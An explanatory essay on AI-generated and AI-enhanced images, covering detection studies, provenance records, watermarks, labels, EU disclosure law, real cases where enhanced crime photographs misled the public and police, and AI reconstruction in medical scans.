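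In *Can You Trust What You See?* (June 2026), Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef used pictures closer to those in ordinary legal disputes. They collected 200 real photographs of things like dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and made synthetic counterparts with six image generators. Each of 136 people without forensic training judged ten real and ten synthetic pictures. They were right 64.8% of the time, excluding the 5% of answers in which they said they were unsure.

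The results depended heavily on the generator. People recognised 93% of the images from the easiest one, Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 51% from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They called 36% of the real photographs synthetic, so they suspected even the hardest fakes somewhat more often than real photographs. The paper's description of the Flux and Gemini results as indistinguishable from chance is therefore a little too pessimistic.

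These error rates would cause serious problems where fakes are rare. If 5% of the photographs sent to an insurer were synthetic, staff as accurate as the participants would flag about 65% of the synthetic ones and 36% of the real ones. About 91% of the flagged photographs would be genuine. The problem would be worst for receipts, since participants mistook 51% of the real ones for fakes.

People had some sense of when they were right. On a seven-point confidence scale, accuracy rose from about 30% at level 2 to 82% at level 7, which meant complete certainty. Even people who felt certain were therefore wrong 18% of the time. The slowest fifth of answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 72% for the fastest fifth, probably because people spent longer on the difficult pictures.

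The AI images in both experiments were generated in full, so the results do not show how often people would notice one redrawn number plate in a real photograph. The plate might be easier to spot if its texture did not match the rest of the car, but it might be harder because almost everything else in the photograph would be genuine. A viewer who correctly suspected AI would still have to work out which part it had changed.

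Guides to spotting AI images may be of limited use for a picture with a redrawn plate. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) sorted the usual giveaways into five types, including distorted anatomy, plastic-looking textures and impossible shadows, in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. A redrawn plate could have none of them. Their experiment, with 50,444 participants, also found that accuracy depended on how complex the scene was, how long people saw it and whether a person had selected the generated images. An investigator who makes several enhancements and keeps the most convincing one makes a similar selection.

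### Asking software whether a picture is real

Tan and colleagues also gave all 1,400 pictures to four AI models that can interpret images, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of the models classified any of the 200 real photographs as synthetic, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

A "synthetic" verdict from these models was therefore strong evidence, but a "real" verdict was almost useless against the best generator. If half the pictures in a pile are real and half come from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, a picture that the average model accepts as real still has a 48.5% chance of being fake. The models' stated confidence didn't help, because all four were less accurate when they reported higher confidence. Newer models may do better, but newer generators may also be harder to detect.

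Programs built to detect AI images can fail after the images are reposted. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, a detector called SAFE recognised 98% of AI images in their original files but less than 1% after the images had passed through social media. DRCT, the best of the 17 detectors, fell only from 94% to 93%, but it recognised just 64% after the images were scanned or rephotographed.

### Signed provenance records

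In a provenance record, the camera or software records what it did at the time, so viewers don't have to guess from the pixels. The main technical standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Platforms including Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn have adopted it.

If the shop's camera supported the standard, it would attach statements to the photograph, such as when it was taken and that a camera captured it. It would also compute a hash, a number derived from the image data that changes completely if even one pixel changes. The camera would then sign the statements and the hash with a secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but forging it requires the secret key. The C2PA specification calls the signed package a manifest.

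When someone opens the photograph in an editing program that supports the standard, the program lists the original as an ingredient and keeps the camera's manifest. After the edit, it creates a second manifest with a new hash and signs it with its own key. This manifest lists actions such as opening, cropping or editing, and can indicate that a trained model produced part of the picture. Version 2 of the specification also lets the program record the coordinates of the changed region. These would be ideal for the number plate, but they are optional, and a manifest without them may show only that someone used AI somewhere in the picture.

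To check the edited picture, a viewer's software recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one, verifies the signature and looks up the signer on a list of trusted organisations. If all of these checks pass, the file has not changed since the editing program signed it. They do not show that the statements in the provenance record are true or complete, or that the caption about the robbery is accurate.

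The camera's own hash matches only the original file, so a viewer with just the edited copy cannot use it to recover the smudged plate. If someone produces the original, the viewer can use the hash to confirm that it is the photograph the camera signed, then compare the two plates.

A screenshot copies the visible pixels into a new file without the manifest. Reposting can also lose the manifest, if the platform removes it or doesn't support the standard. The new file has no signature to test, so it doesn't fail the check. The check can't distinguish it from a photograph taken by a camera that never made a record, so a missing manifest is weak evidence of an image's origin or authenticity.

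A valid manifest can also mislead people who expect too much from it. If someone displays a fake picture on a screen and photographs it with a camera that signs its images, the manifest will correctly show that a camera took the photograph. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite earlier research in which people confused the credibility of a picture with the credibility of its provenance display.

### Watermarks

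An invisible watermark can survive a screenshot because it is encoded in the picture's pixels. Google has added one, called SynthID, to images from its own generators since 2023. Modern systems use neural networks trained to add and read the mark.

Suppose a program marks a picture by raising or lowering each pixel by one brightness level according to a secret pattern of pluses and minuses. To look for the mark, a detector takes the difference between each pixel and its surroundings, reverses the sign wherever the pattern has a minus, and averages the results. The average is close to 1 in a marked picture and close to 0 in an unmarked one, where the differences mostly cancel.

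If the differences have a standard deviation of 20, the average over 10,000 pixels has a standard deviation of 20/√10,000, or 0.2. A detector that reports a mark when the average exceeds 0.6 would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 740 and find about 98% of the marked ones. If compression during a repost halved the strength of the mark, the detector would find only about 31% of the marked pictures. A lightly compressed screenshot would weaken the mark less.

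By the same arithmetic, a watermark is poor at locating a small edit. If only the redrawn plate carried the mark and it covered 100 of the 10,000 pixels, the expected average for the whole picture would be 0.01, far too small to detect. Checking those 100 pixels alone would not help, because their expected average would be 1 with a standard deviation of 2. If the tool marked the whole picture instead, the detector would find the mark easily but could not distinguish the invented plate from the recorded car.

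Watermarks usually carry a message too short to hold an edit history, but the message can identify a manifest stored elsewhere. The C2PA specification calls this a soft binding. It lets software find the manifest again after a screenshot has removed it from the file. This works only if the watermark survives, someone has kept the manifest, and the viewer's software checks the place where it is stored.

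### What labels do to belief

Whatever the underlying technology, most people would see only a short label. In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested the effect of such labels on 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union. Everyone judged the same 24 social media posts, each with a claim and a picture. Half the posts had human-made pictures, split evenly between true and false claims, and the other half paired true and false claims with AI-generated pictures.

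One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. In another group, the labelling was wrong for a third of the pictures, so some AI pictures had no label and some human-made ones were labelled "AI-Generated". The researchers told both labelled groups that the platform labelled images that might be AI-generated.

People correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it did not. The paper reports the other effects as test statistics, but its statistical model's coefficients allow a rough estimate of how many people would believe a typical post of each kind.

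| Post | Believed without labels on the platform | Believed with labels on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | 16% | 14% |
| True claim, AI picture | 45% | 40% |
| False claim, human-made picture | 28% | 32% |
| True claim, human-made picture | 35% | 36% |

The last difference was not statistically significant, but the other three were. Labels reduced belief in both false and true claims with AI pictures. Labelling AI pictures also made people more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled, human-made pictures. Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that it was true.

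The side effects were at least as large as the benefit. Participants' overall ability to separate true claims from false ones fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where zero means guessing. Half the posts in the experiment had AI pictures, and half the claims were false. A real platform would have a different mix, so labels could do more good or more harm there.

Participants kept following the labels when a third of the labels were wrong. They also had little idea how accurate the labels were. In the group with perfect labels, 67% said they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures. Even so, about 76% of people in the two groups that saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

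The experiment did not include partly generated pictures, but the same habit could mislead someone looking at the photograph of the car. They might dismiss the whole picture if it had a label, or trust the plate if it did not. An unedited photograph with a false caption would also seem more credible because it had no label.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) examines how people respond while viewing labelled pictures. Thirty people saw AI-generated and real faces marked "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or not at all, and some of the labels were wrong. The researchers tracked the participants' eyes and recorded electrical activity in the brain through sensors on the scalp (EEG).

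With labels, people looked at the AI faces in about 4% more glances, each about 5% shorter. The number of glances at real faces hardly rose. Labels did not clearly change the total viewing time. The paper also reports that any label affected an early brain response and that wrong labels affected a later one, but the 95% intervals for both effects include zero. The EEG results are therefore only weak evidence that labels change how the brain processes a face.

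The paper argues that viewers depend on labels because they cannot tell AI faces from real ones. Its pictures do not support this well, because the researchers selected AI faces that other people had reliably recognised as artificial. The real faces also came from a different collection, with white backgrounds and grey clothing, which could explain some of the differences in how people looked at the two sets.

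The labels were in the bottom right corner of each picture. If a photograph's number plate had been edited, a corner label would draw the eye to the corner and not show that the plate was the doubtful part. A mark on the plate itself would be more useful, like the uncertainty maps that some enhancement programs produce.

### What image tools tell the person using them

An AI tool could warn the person enhancing an image about the result's limits before anyone else sees it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all filled in the covered parts of faces in Cooper and Farid's test, but the test's similarity scores don't measure how often a tool would refuse an ordinary user or add a warning.

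The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, include a general rule that a model should communicate uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. A request to sharpen a face "so I can see who it is" seems to meet that condition. A suitable reply would explain that the model can draw a plausible face but cannot recover the real one. The rule is evidence of what OpenAI intends, but tests with realistic requests are needed to show whether its models follow it.

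Refusing every such request would prevent one tool from inventing a suspect's face, but it would also stop people from restoring damaged family portraits. A caveat lets the user decide, but it appears in the conversation, while the picture is a separate file. A detective who reads the caveat may then email the picture to a colleague without the warning.

OpenAI attaches C2PA records to images made with ChatGPT. These give some indication of a file's origin, but a screenshot doesn't preserve them. The record also shows only that a model generated the image, not that it invented a particular detail, such as a person's chin. A short note across the reconstructed area would be harder to miss, though someone could still crop it out. The tool could also offer to adjust only the brightness or contrast before reconstructing anything.

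People may still make mistakes after reading a warning, as in the memory experiment with pictures labelled "AI-enhanced". A warning about a specific region of the image might work better than a general warning that AI can make errors, because the user could check that region against the original.

### Disclosure duties in the European Union

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this disclosure compulsory. Under the Act's timetable, it has applied since 2 August 2026. It places separate duties on providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally.

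Providers must make their systems' output detectable by software as artificially generated or manipulated. Signed records and watermarks are two ways to do this. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to comply, so an unmarked picture from late 2026 may come from an older system.

The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or that do not substantially alter the picture or its meaning. Brightening the photograph of the car would probably qualify. Replacing an unreadable plate with a readable one should not qualify, because it changes what the picture appears to prove, even though the plate covers few pixels. Sharpening is harder to classify, because the same program might leave the meaning of one photograph intact and change a digit in another.

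The Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which it defines as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The definition does not require an intention to deceive, so a well-meant enhancement could meet it. But an officer who believes that a program "only sharpens" may not realise that it has added something false, and so may not disclose it.

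Both duties also exempt uses that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. Article 50 may therefore not apply to police who enhance a suspect's face during an investigation, and the rules of evidence determine whether prosecutors must disclose the enhancement to a court. The duty to disclose deepfakes does not apply to a private person who edits a picture for personal, non-professional reasons, because that person is not a deployer under the Act.

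## Police appeals, public accusations and enhanced photographs

The European disclosure rules would have done little in the best-documented cases of enhanced crime photographs. These happened in the United States, where private individuals asked chatbots to sharpen or unmask a face and others, including a sheriff and a senator, shared the results.

People who share an AI-enhanced picture can make three errors. Some don't know that software has altered it. Others know, but think the software has recovered detail hidden in the recording. Others know that the picture may be wrong and share it anyway. A label can help people who are unaware of the alteration, but it does less for those who believe in recovery, because they take "AI-enhanced" to mean that real detail has been recovered. Someone who shares a picture despite doubting it may not overtrust it. Telling these errors apart requires evidence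 of what the person knew at the time, which is often missing.

### The suspect in the Charlie Kirk shooting

On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. The FBI then published security-camera pictures of a "person of interest". DW's *Fact check* (2025) counts six released before the arrest. Only one showed the face from the front, and a cap and sunglasses hid part of it.

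Several people on X asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to enhance the pictures, according to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*. The table combines differences between the FBI's photographs and various AI versions, as reported by PolitiFact, DW, CBS News and FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*. No single version is known to have had all of these differences.

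| Detail | FBI photographs | AI versions |
|---|---|---|
| Left wrist | No watch | A watch |
| Shirt | A US flag with what looked like an eagle | A distorted flag, or a white patch with random shapes |
| Shoelaces | Apparently white | Black |
| Background | Someone in a light shirt on the stairs in front of the suspect | Someone in black trousers directly behind him |
| Face | Grainy | Smooth and waxy, and in one version much older |

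One request to improve a photograph's quality produced an image of a man who looked like Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Krystyna Sikora, a research analyst, told PolitiFact that AI models repeat patterns from their training images, including the flaws in low-quality ones. That could explain the waxy skin.

The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted one of these pictures on Facebook and called it a "much clearer image of the suspect". Users shared the post more than 1,000 times. Others circulated a sharpened video. The X post containing it gave the FBI's phone number and asked for tips, and Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) reports that the person who posted the video admitted using generative AI.

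On 12 September, authorities released a mugshot of the arrested man, 22-year-old Tyler Robinson. Some people compared it with an AI-enhanced image that they took for an FBI photograph and concluded that police had the wrong man. One TikTok user pointed to differences in the mouth, chin and nose. The differences were real, but they arose because the AI image was inaccurate. The commenters in Auckland later made the same kind of mistake about the bass guitar.

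If an arrested man doesn't match an AI-enhanced picture of the suspect, that is weak evidence that police have the wrong man. Suppose police are 99% likely to have the right man, and a wrong man would fail to match the picture 95% of the time. If the picture is a clear photograph, the right man might fail to match it only 5% of the time. A mismatch would then lower the chance that police have the right man from 99% to about 84%, which would be a good reason to check again. But if the picture is an AI-enhanced version that the right man would fail to match 60% of the time, a mismatch would lower the chance only to about 98.4%.

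Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, told FOX 13 News that the pictures could hamper the investigation by producing false tips. He also thought that someone who recognised the real suspect might not call because the suspect didn't look like the more widely shared AI picture. Both harms are plausible, but none of the reports identifies a lost tip or wasted police time. The documented harm is public doubt about the arrest.

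CBS News also found ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect before authorities named him. CBS didn't link those mistakes to the enhanced pictures, so they aren't evidence that an invented face led anyone to name the wrong person.

Fact-checkers corrected the claims by comparing the AI versions with the FBI's photographs. DW also made its own sharpened version with ChatGPT to show how easily such a tool can produce one.

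The TikTok user who doubted the mugshot seems not to have known about the alteration. The people who asked Grok for help knew they were using AI, and a Facebook user who posted an "AI clean up" seems to have believed it recovered detail.

The sheriff's office probably made two errors. First, its caption presented the picture as another photograph of the suspect, which suggests that it didn't know about the alteration, although a Grok watermark was visible. *Computer, Enhance*, an article in the newsletter The Present Age, cites a report by the broadcaster KUTV in which a sergeant said the sheriff had posted it "in an attempt to be helpful". Second, the office knowingly kept sharing a doubtful picture when it later added a disclaimer but refused to remove the post, telling a commenter that government agencies are discouraged from deleting posts. The disclaimer warned of distorted glasses,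 shirt decals and skin, but the quoted wording did not warn that the face might not be the suspect's.

### The masked agent in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed 37-year-old Renee Good in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask that hid his lower face in the eyewitness videos. X users asked Grok to "unmask" him, and it generated a complete face.

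NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the picture was circulating by late that day, along with the name Steve Grove. By the next morning, people were directing their anger at two men with that name who had no link to the shooting. One was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The other, Steven Grove, owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and woke to find his Facebook page under attack.

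NPR reported only that the publisher's name and the generated picture circulated together, and said that the origin of the name was unclear. CP24's *Here's how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* cites NPR for the stronger claim that the image contributed to the false identification. Someone may have seen a resemblance to the publisher in the generated face, or the name may have come first and the picture made it more convincing. The Star Tribune suspected a "coordinated online disinformation campaign", in which case someone may have chosen the name deliberately.

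The attack on the gun-shop owner suggests that at least some of the accusers cared more about the name than the face. He lived in another state, didn't go by "Steve", and told a local newspaper that he had 20 inches of hair. People searching for a man who resembled the picture would have had little reason to choose both him and the publisher.

The Star Tribune, NPR and other news organisations identified the agent as Jonathan Ross. Court documents showed that a car had dragged him during a traffic stop the previous June. Those records were a far better basis for identifying him than a reconstructed face, since Cooper and Farid's measurements show that a reconstruction can resemble many strangers even when it resembles the right person.

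People who asked Grok to reveal the agent's face apparently believed that the software could recover it. It is less clear what people who shared the picture believed. According to *Computer, Enhance*, one Threads user posted an AI picture of the agent and urged others to find his address, in a post that received thousands of likes. That user was ready to act on the picture, but the post doesn't show whether they thought it was a photograph.

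A month later, a user who made a similar request seemed more aware that the picture he was sharing might be wrong. The FBI had released doorbell footage of a masked figure at the home of Nancy Guthrie, an 84-year-old woman missing from near Tucson, Arizona. The user publicly asked Grok on X to remove the mask and called the result "better than nothing". He knew software had made the face, and his comment suggests he expected it to be imperfect. But a wrong face can be worse than none, because it can draw suspicion to an innocent person who resembles it and away from the person under the mask.

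### The enhanced frame of Alex Pretti's shooting

On 24 January 2026, federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, also in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting from several angles. The videos show Pretti holding a phone before agents tackled him, and an agent taking a gun from the holster on Pretti's belt, according to reporting collected in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026).

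Someone used AI to sharpen a blurry frame from one of these videos. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) found that the general shapes matched the video but many details did not. In the enhanced image, a kneeling agent was missing his head and hands, and the bottom of a man's boot looked like a jagged rock. Briceño adds that a rifle seemed partly sunk into the ground, and that the object in Pretti's right hand resembled a handgun.

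Thousands of people shared the picture. Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois displayed it on the Senate floor during a speech condemning the killing. He introduced it as "a photo of that scene", according to Grabien's *Dem Sen. Durbin Used a Fake, AI Generated Image*. His office later told the news agency AFP that staff had not realised it was altered. Goldhamer and Chopra (2026) also report in *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* that some social media users claimed the object in Pretti's hand was a weapon.

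People used the same picture to support two opposing arguments, which relied on different details. Durbin wanted to show the violence of the shooting, and the genuine video does show Pretti falling beside an agent holding a handgun. Durbin still made a serious mistake by presenting invented detail to the Senate as a photograph. The opposing claim, that Pretti was holding a weapon, relied on an object that the software had redrawn.

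The gun was in dispute regardless of the picture. The Department of Homeland Security said that Pretti had approached agents with a 9 mm handgun and that they had fired in self-defence, but videos contradicted this account. The altered frame seemed to offer visual proof of the department's version. It may also have seemed plausible because Pretti did have a gun, though it was in its holster.

After the department released a photograph of the weapon that agents had confiscated, other people enhanced blurry footage to try to match the gun in it to the photograph. Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat told CTV News that the tools produced a sharp, detailed weapon that did not match the real one. These users seem to have believed that enhancement recovers real detail, since they treated the enhanced footage as evidence of what the camera had recorded. The photograph of the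 real weapon made their mistake unusually easy to detect.

*Computer, Enhance* describes a similar problem with a Facebook video that supposedly showed an officer accidentally firing Pretti's gun. The video received 45 million views. Lead Stories found that the software had added a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks to the original. The creator had labelled the video "AI enhanced", but this did not make clear to viewers that the apparent gunshot was invented.

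In his speech, Durbin also accused the Trump administration of telling people not to believe their eyes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Responds To The Killing Of Alex Pretti On The Senate Floor*. The altered picture made that accusation easier to attack, and several X users demanded an apology. *Computer, Enhance* reports that people also began to dismiss genuine videos of the shooting as fake, but gives no figure.

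Anyone who looked closely at the picture could see that a head was missing. PolitiFact also used Google's Gemini to find a SynthID watermark, which showed that a Google tool had created or edited the image. The other videos could show what Pretti had been holding, which the watermark could not.

The picture may have stayed in use after the correction. The Federalist's *Top Dem Uses Fabricated AI Photo of ICE* (2026), from a conservative outlet hostile to the politicians involved, reports that an apparent staff member held it up at a House hearing in February, after Durbin's office had admitted its mistake. The report doesn't establish whether that person knew the picture had been altered.

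If its explanation is accurate, Durbin's office did not know its picture had been edited. The cable channel MS NOW gave the same explanation for a different picture, a portrait of Pretti in which AI had broadened his shoulders. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026) reports that the channel took the portrait from the internet without realising it had been edited.

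Two other people who shared the shooting picture are harder to classify. Raymond Thomas, a retired US general, posted it without a caption in reply to government officials' statements about the shooting, so his post doesn't show what he knew or meant. Kay Burley, a former Sky News presenter, called it a "deeply troubling image". When someone told her it was AI-generated, she replied that there was a difference between a photo and an image. Her reply defends her choice of words but doesn't show that she knew about the alteration when she posted the picture.

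### Police who enhance their own pictures

In January 2026, police in League City, Texas, published an AI-enhanced mugshot of a woman they had arrested for alleged organised retail theft. Detention officers had taken a blurry booking photograph, and an officer sharpened it with the design program Canva for press releases and Facebook. A sergeant told Shay (2026, *League City police to review policies*) that the officer had "clarified it" and had not meant to change the woman's appearance.

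His explanation suggests that the department made the mistake of believing AI could recover missing detail. It knew it had used AI, but it treated the result as a clearer view of the same face. Nobody had to identify the woman from the picture, since she was already under arrest, and neither of the news reports on the case describes a wrong detail or a decision that depended on one. The picture could still have misled people about what she looked like, including a witness to one of the alleged thefts. She was in jail when Shay's report appeared, so taking another photograph would have been safer.

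Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny* reports that the department had no formal AI policy, but planned to review its practices and promised to make sure staff took clear mugshots in the first place. A defence lawyer objected to the edit because many people already distrusted AI and the police. The Arkansas case gives that concern some support. Putman reports that the drug-seizure photograph the sheriff's office tidied with AI made social media users question whether the arrest and the evidence were real.

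The sheriff's office in Martin County, North Carolina, used AI to sharpen a blurry image and posted it online to try to identify people connected with a break-in at the East Carolina Motor Speedway. This use was riskier because a member of the public who trusted a feature the AI had invented could have named an innocent person.

In September 2026, Sheriff Drew Robinson withdrew the image and took responsibility for it. According to Public Radio East's *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*, he said the software could depict people inaccurately. The office will now use only unaltered images to identify suspects. The report doesn't say what the tool changed or whether anyone gave police a wrong name.

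The investigators' use of AI "to clarify" the picture suggests that they too expected it to recover detail. Robinson's response was better than Washington County's because taking the picture down stops the office from distributing a face that may be inaccurate, although it can't retrieve copies people have already saved.

### Photorealistic sketches in Goodyear

In Goodyear, Arizona, police officer Mike Bonasera uses ChatGPT to turn his hand-drawn sketches of suspects into images that look like photographs. He bases each sketch on an interview with a witness, who stays to suggest changes and approves the final image. No camera recorded the suspect, so the image is wholly synthetic, and its only connection to the suspect is the witness's memory.

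The department had used the method twice by December 2025, for an attempted kidnapping in April and a shooting in November. Both pictures carried a disclaimer, quoted in PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects*, that the image "does not depict a real person". Neither case had led to an arrest by then.

Bonasera mainly argues that a pencil drawing attracts too little attention. In *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* (2025), he describes a "deluge of tips" after the April picture. More tips are useful only if some are right and detectives have time to check them. Suppose a sketch brings in 20 tips and a realistic picture brings in 200. The 180 extra tips may be worth checking if realism also doubles the chance that one of them names the right person, but not if that chance stays the same.

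Before using the method on open cases, Bonasera tried it on old sketches of people police had since arrested. Police1's *Ariz. PD uses AI to enhance suspect sketches* reports that the results impressed him, his chief and the county attorney. This informal test is weak evidence, because people who already know the answer can easily see a resemblance. A better test would ask people unfamiliar with the cases to pick the suspect from several similar faces, using either the pencil sketch or the AI picture. It should also count how often each version leads them to pick an innocent person.

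Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, says in Phoenix New Times' *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts have doubts* that a sketch looks uncertain, which helps people judge how much to rely on it. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warns in the same article that the public may notice a picture that is badly wrong but miss several small errors that together make a large difference. Bonasera has acknowledged that a realistic image may suggest more certainty than police have.

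Phoenix New Times found that the department's first AI suspect, a man with a thick brown moustache, looked strikingly similar to an AI-generated action figure of Bonasera that the department had posted one day earlier. The accidental resemblance doesn't prove the suspect picture wrong, but it shows how easily a generated face can look like someone with no connection to the crime.

Bonasera also says the realistic pictures help witnesses describe a face more precisely, and that he gave the November suspect a surprised expression because the witness kept mentioning one. But a witness who sees a realistic face may start to remember that face instead of the suspect's, just as people in the memory experiments remembered details from altered photographs. The witness's approval therefore can't rule out mistakes that the picture helped create, and a later identification by the same witness would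 be weaker evidence.

None of the three errors fits the Goodyear case well. The department knows that the face is synthetic, says so publicly, and does not claim to have recovered a photograph. It describes the pictures as leads, not grounds for arrest, although a disclaimer can't guarantee that everyone who sees the face will treat it only as a lead.

### A dead man's face with its eyes open

Police in Grosse Ile, Michigan, had a stronger case for using a generated picture when they tried to identify a man whose body was recovered from the Detroit River on 8 September. Chief Todd Brozek told WXYZ that the body showed no signs of decomposition, and that police had used AI only to show the man with his eyes open. They hoped to identify him respectfully, without publishing photographs from the day of the recovery.

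If the software did only what Brozek described, most of the face came from the recording. But the tool may have changed more than the eyes, since some programs redraw the whole image when asked for a small edit. Police had the body, so they could compare the picture with it and catch a changed nose or chin before releasing the image. They could not make this check for a masked agent or an escaped suspect.

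Police could also check any name the public suggested. They published the man's approximate age, height and weight, and said he had tattoos on his back, shoulders and chest. Fingerprints, dental records or DNA might confirm or rule out a match. A wrong suggestion could greatly distress a family, but it would not put an innocent person under suspicion of a crime.

The picture is therefore useful if it prompts someone to call, even if they don't recognise every detail. Its realism also has a legitimate purpose, because relatives may find it easier to look at than a photograph of a body. WXYZ did not report whether anyone identified the man, so the argument for this use depends on its low risk and good checks rather than a known success.

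### Arrests, charges and use of force

A narrow search of news coverage found no arrest, charge or use of force that anyone had traced to a generated detail. This is only weak evidence that no such case has occurred, because the search covered only US cases and police may use an enhanced picture during an investigation without publishing it.

To trace a wrongful arrest to an enhanced picture, someone would need the original recording, the enhanced version, and evidence that officers relied on a detail that appeared only in the enhanced version. Showing that police had the picture and arrested the wrong person would not be enough, because the picture might have had no effect if police already suspected the person or a witness named them independently.

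A wrongful arrest in Florida shows why false facial-recognition matches should be distinguished from errors caused by AI enhancement. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) describes how police looking for a suspected child abductor took phone pictures of security footage playing on a screen. A facial-recognition program reported a match with 93% confidence, and in August 2024 deputies arrested a man who lived hundreds of miles away. Prosecutors dropped the charges after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work. The ACLU says in its lawsuit that the pictures were low in resolution and that the suspect's face was partly in shadow, but Reason reports no AI enhancement.

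The lawsuit also lists leads that police did not follow. The suspect had collected food ordered in advance, so the restaurant might have had his name and payment details. Its manager also recognised him as a regular customer. Police could have pursued both leads without a clearer picture of his face.

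## Medical scans and remote operation

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records signals, and software computes a picture from them. A radiologist therefore has no original picture to check the scan against, unlike a detective, who can compare an enhanced face with the blurred photograph. Hospitals relied on computed images long before generative AI. AI changes how much of the picture comes from the patient and how much from a model trained on other people's scans.

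### Why hospitals accept computed images

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, which describe how brightness varies across the body, from broad shapes to fine edges. It records them line by line, at a speed limited by the hardware. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues explain in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* (2024) that long scans are uncomfortable and that patients blur the picture if they move. One way to shorten a scan is to record fewer lines. If a full scan records 320 lines in eight minutes, a fourfold acceleration records 80 of them in two minutes.

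Software can recover some of the information in the missing lines without guessing, by combining signals from several receiving coils in different positions. This technique dates from the 1990s. In the early 2000s, researchers added hand-written priors, such as the rule that a few basic patterns are enough to describe a scan. Neural networks instead learn the prior from earlier scans.

In positron emission tomography (PET), a scanner detects radiation resulting from a radioactive tracer injected into the patient. A smaller injection or a shorter scan makes the picture grainier, and AI can reduce the graininess. *Implantation of an Artificial Intelligence Denoising Algorithm Using SubtlePET™ with Various Radiotracers* (Zhang-Yin, Dragusin and colleagues, 2025) describes the routine use of one such program at a hospital in Luxembourg. The hospital shortened its scans by 25%. It also reduced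 the average injection of the most common tracer by 41% for patients with a body mass index below 25 and by 16% for those above 30. The average number of patients scanned per day rose from about 26 to 31.

The hospital also rated every AI-processed image in its sample as good enough to interpret, compared with 65% of conventional ones. The raters judged noise and contrast, so a clear image with a false spot could have scored well. The paper reports that lesions remained at least as easy to detect, but it analysed only 58 scans in detail. If the software added a false lesion to one scan in 100, a sample of 58 would contain no false lesions about 56% of the time.

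Hospitals have two advantages over a detective with footage from a shop camera. The equation *y = Ax + n* describes both problems, but engineers usually know a scanner's *A* much better than a detective knows the shop camera's. Developers can also test their software against complete scans or a phantom, an object whose internal structure they know.

### How a learned prior can add or remove a lesion

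Many reconstruction methods look for the picture with the lowest value of

mismatch with the measurements + λ × prior penalty

The penalty is high for pictures that look unusual, and λ sets its weight. As an example with invented numbers, suppose λ is 1 and the software compares a picture with a lesion to a picture without one for each of two patients.

| Patient | Picture | Mismatch | Penalty | Total |
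|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a lesion | With lesion | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Has a lesion | Without lesion | 5 | 1 | **6** |
| Healthy | With lesion | 4 | 1 | **5** |
| Healthy | Without lesion | 3 | 3 | 6 |

For both patients, the true picture fits the measurements better, but the software produces the false one. The first patient's lesion is where the training scans rarely had one, so the penalty outweighs the better fit and the software returns healthy tissue. The second patient's scan shows an organ that often had lesions in the training scans, so the software adds one. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026) gives the liver as an example of an organ where this could happen.

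Four times as many measurements would roughly quadruple each mismatch and leave the penalties unchanged. The first patient's totals would then be 16 with the lesion and 21 without it, and the second patient's would be 17 with a lesion and 15 without one. The software would choose correctly both times. A fourfold acceleration removes those extra measurements, so the prior has more influence on a faster scan.

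A developer could also lower λ, which would protect the first patient's lesion but leave more noise in every picture, and noise can hide lesions too. Some of the best current networks alternate between adjusting the picture to match the measurements more closely and using a neural network to remove noise and artefacts. They have the same problem, because a small lesion that the scanner barely recorded can look like noise.

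### The second fastMRI challenge

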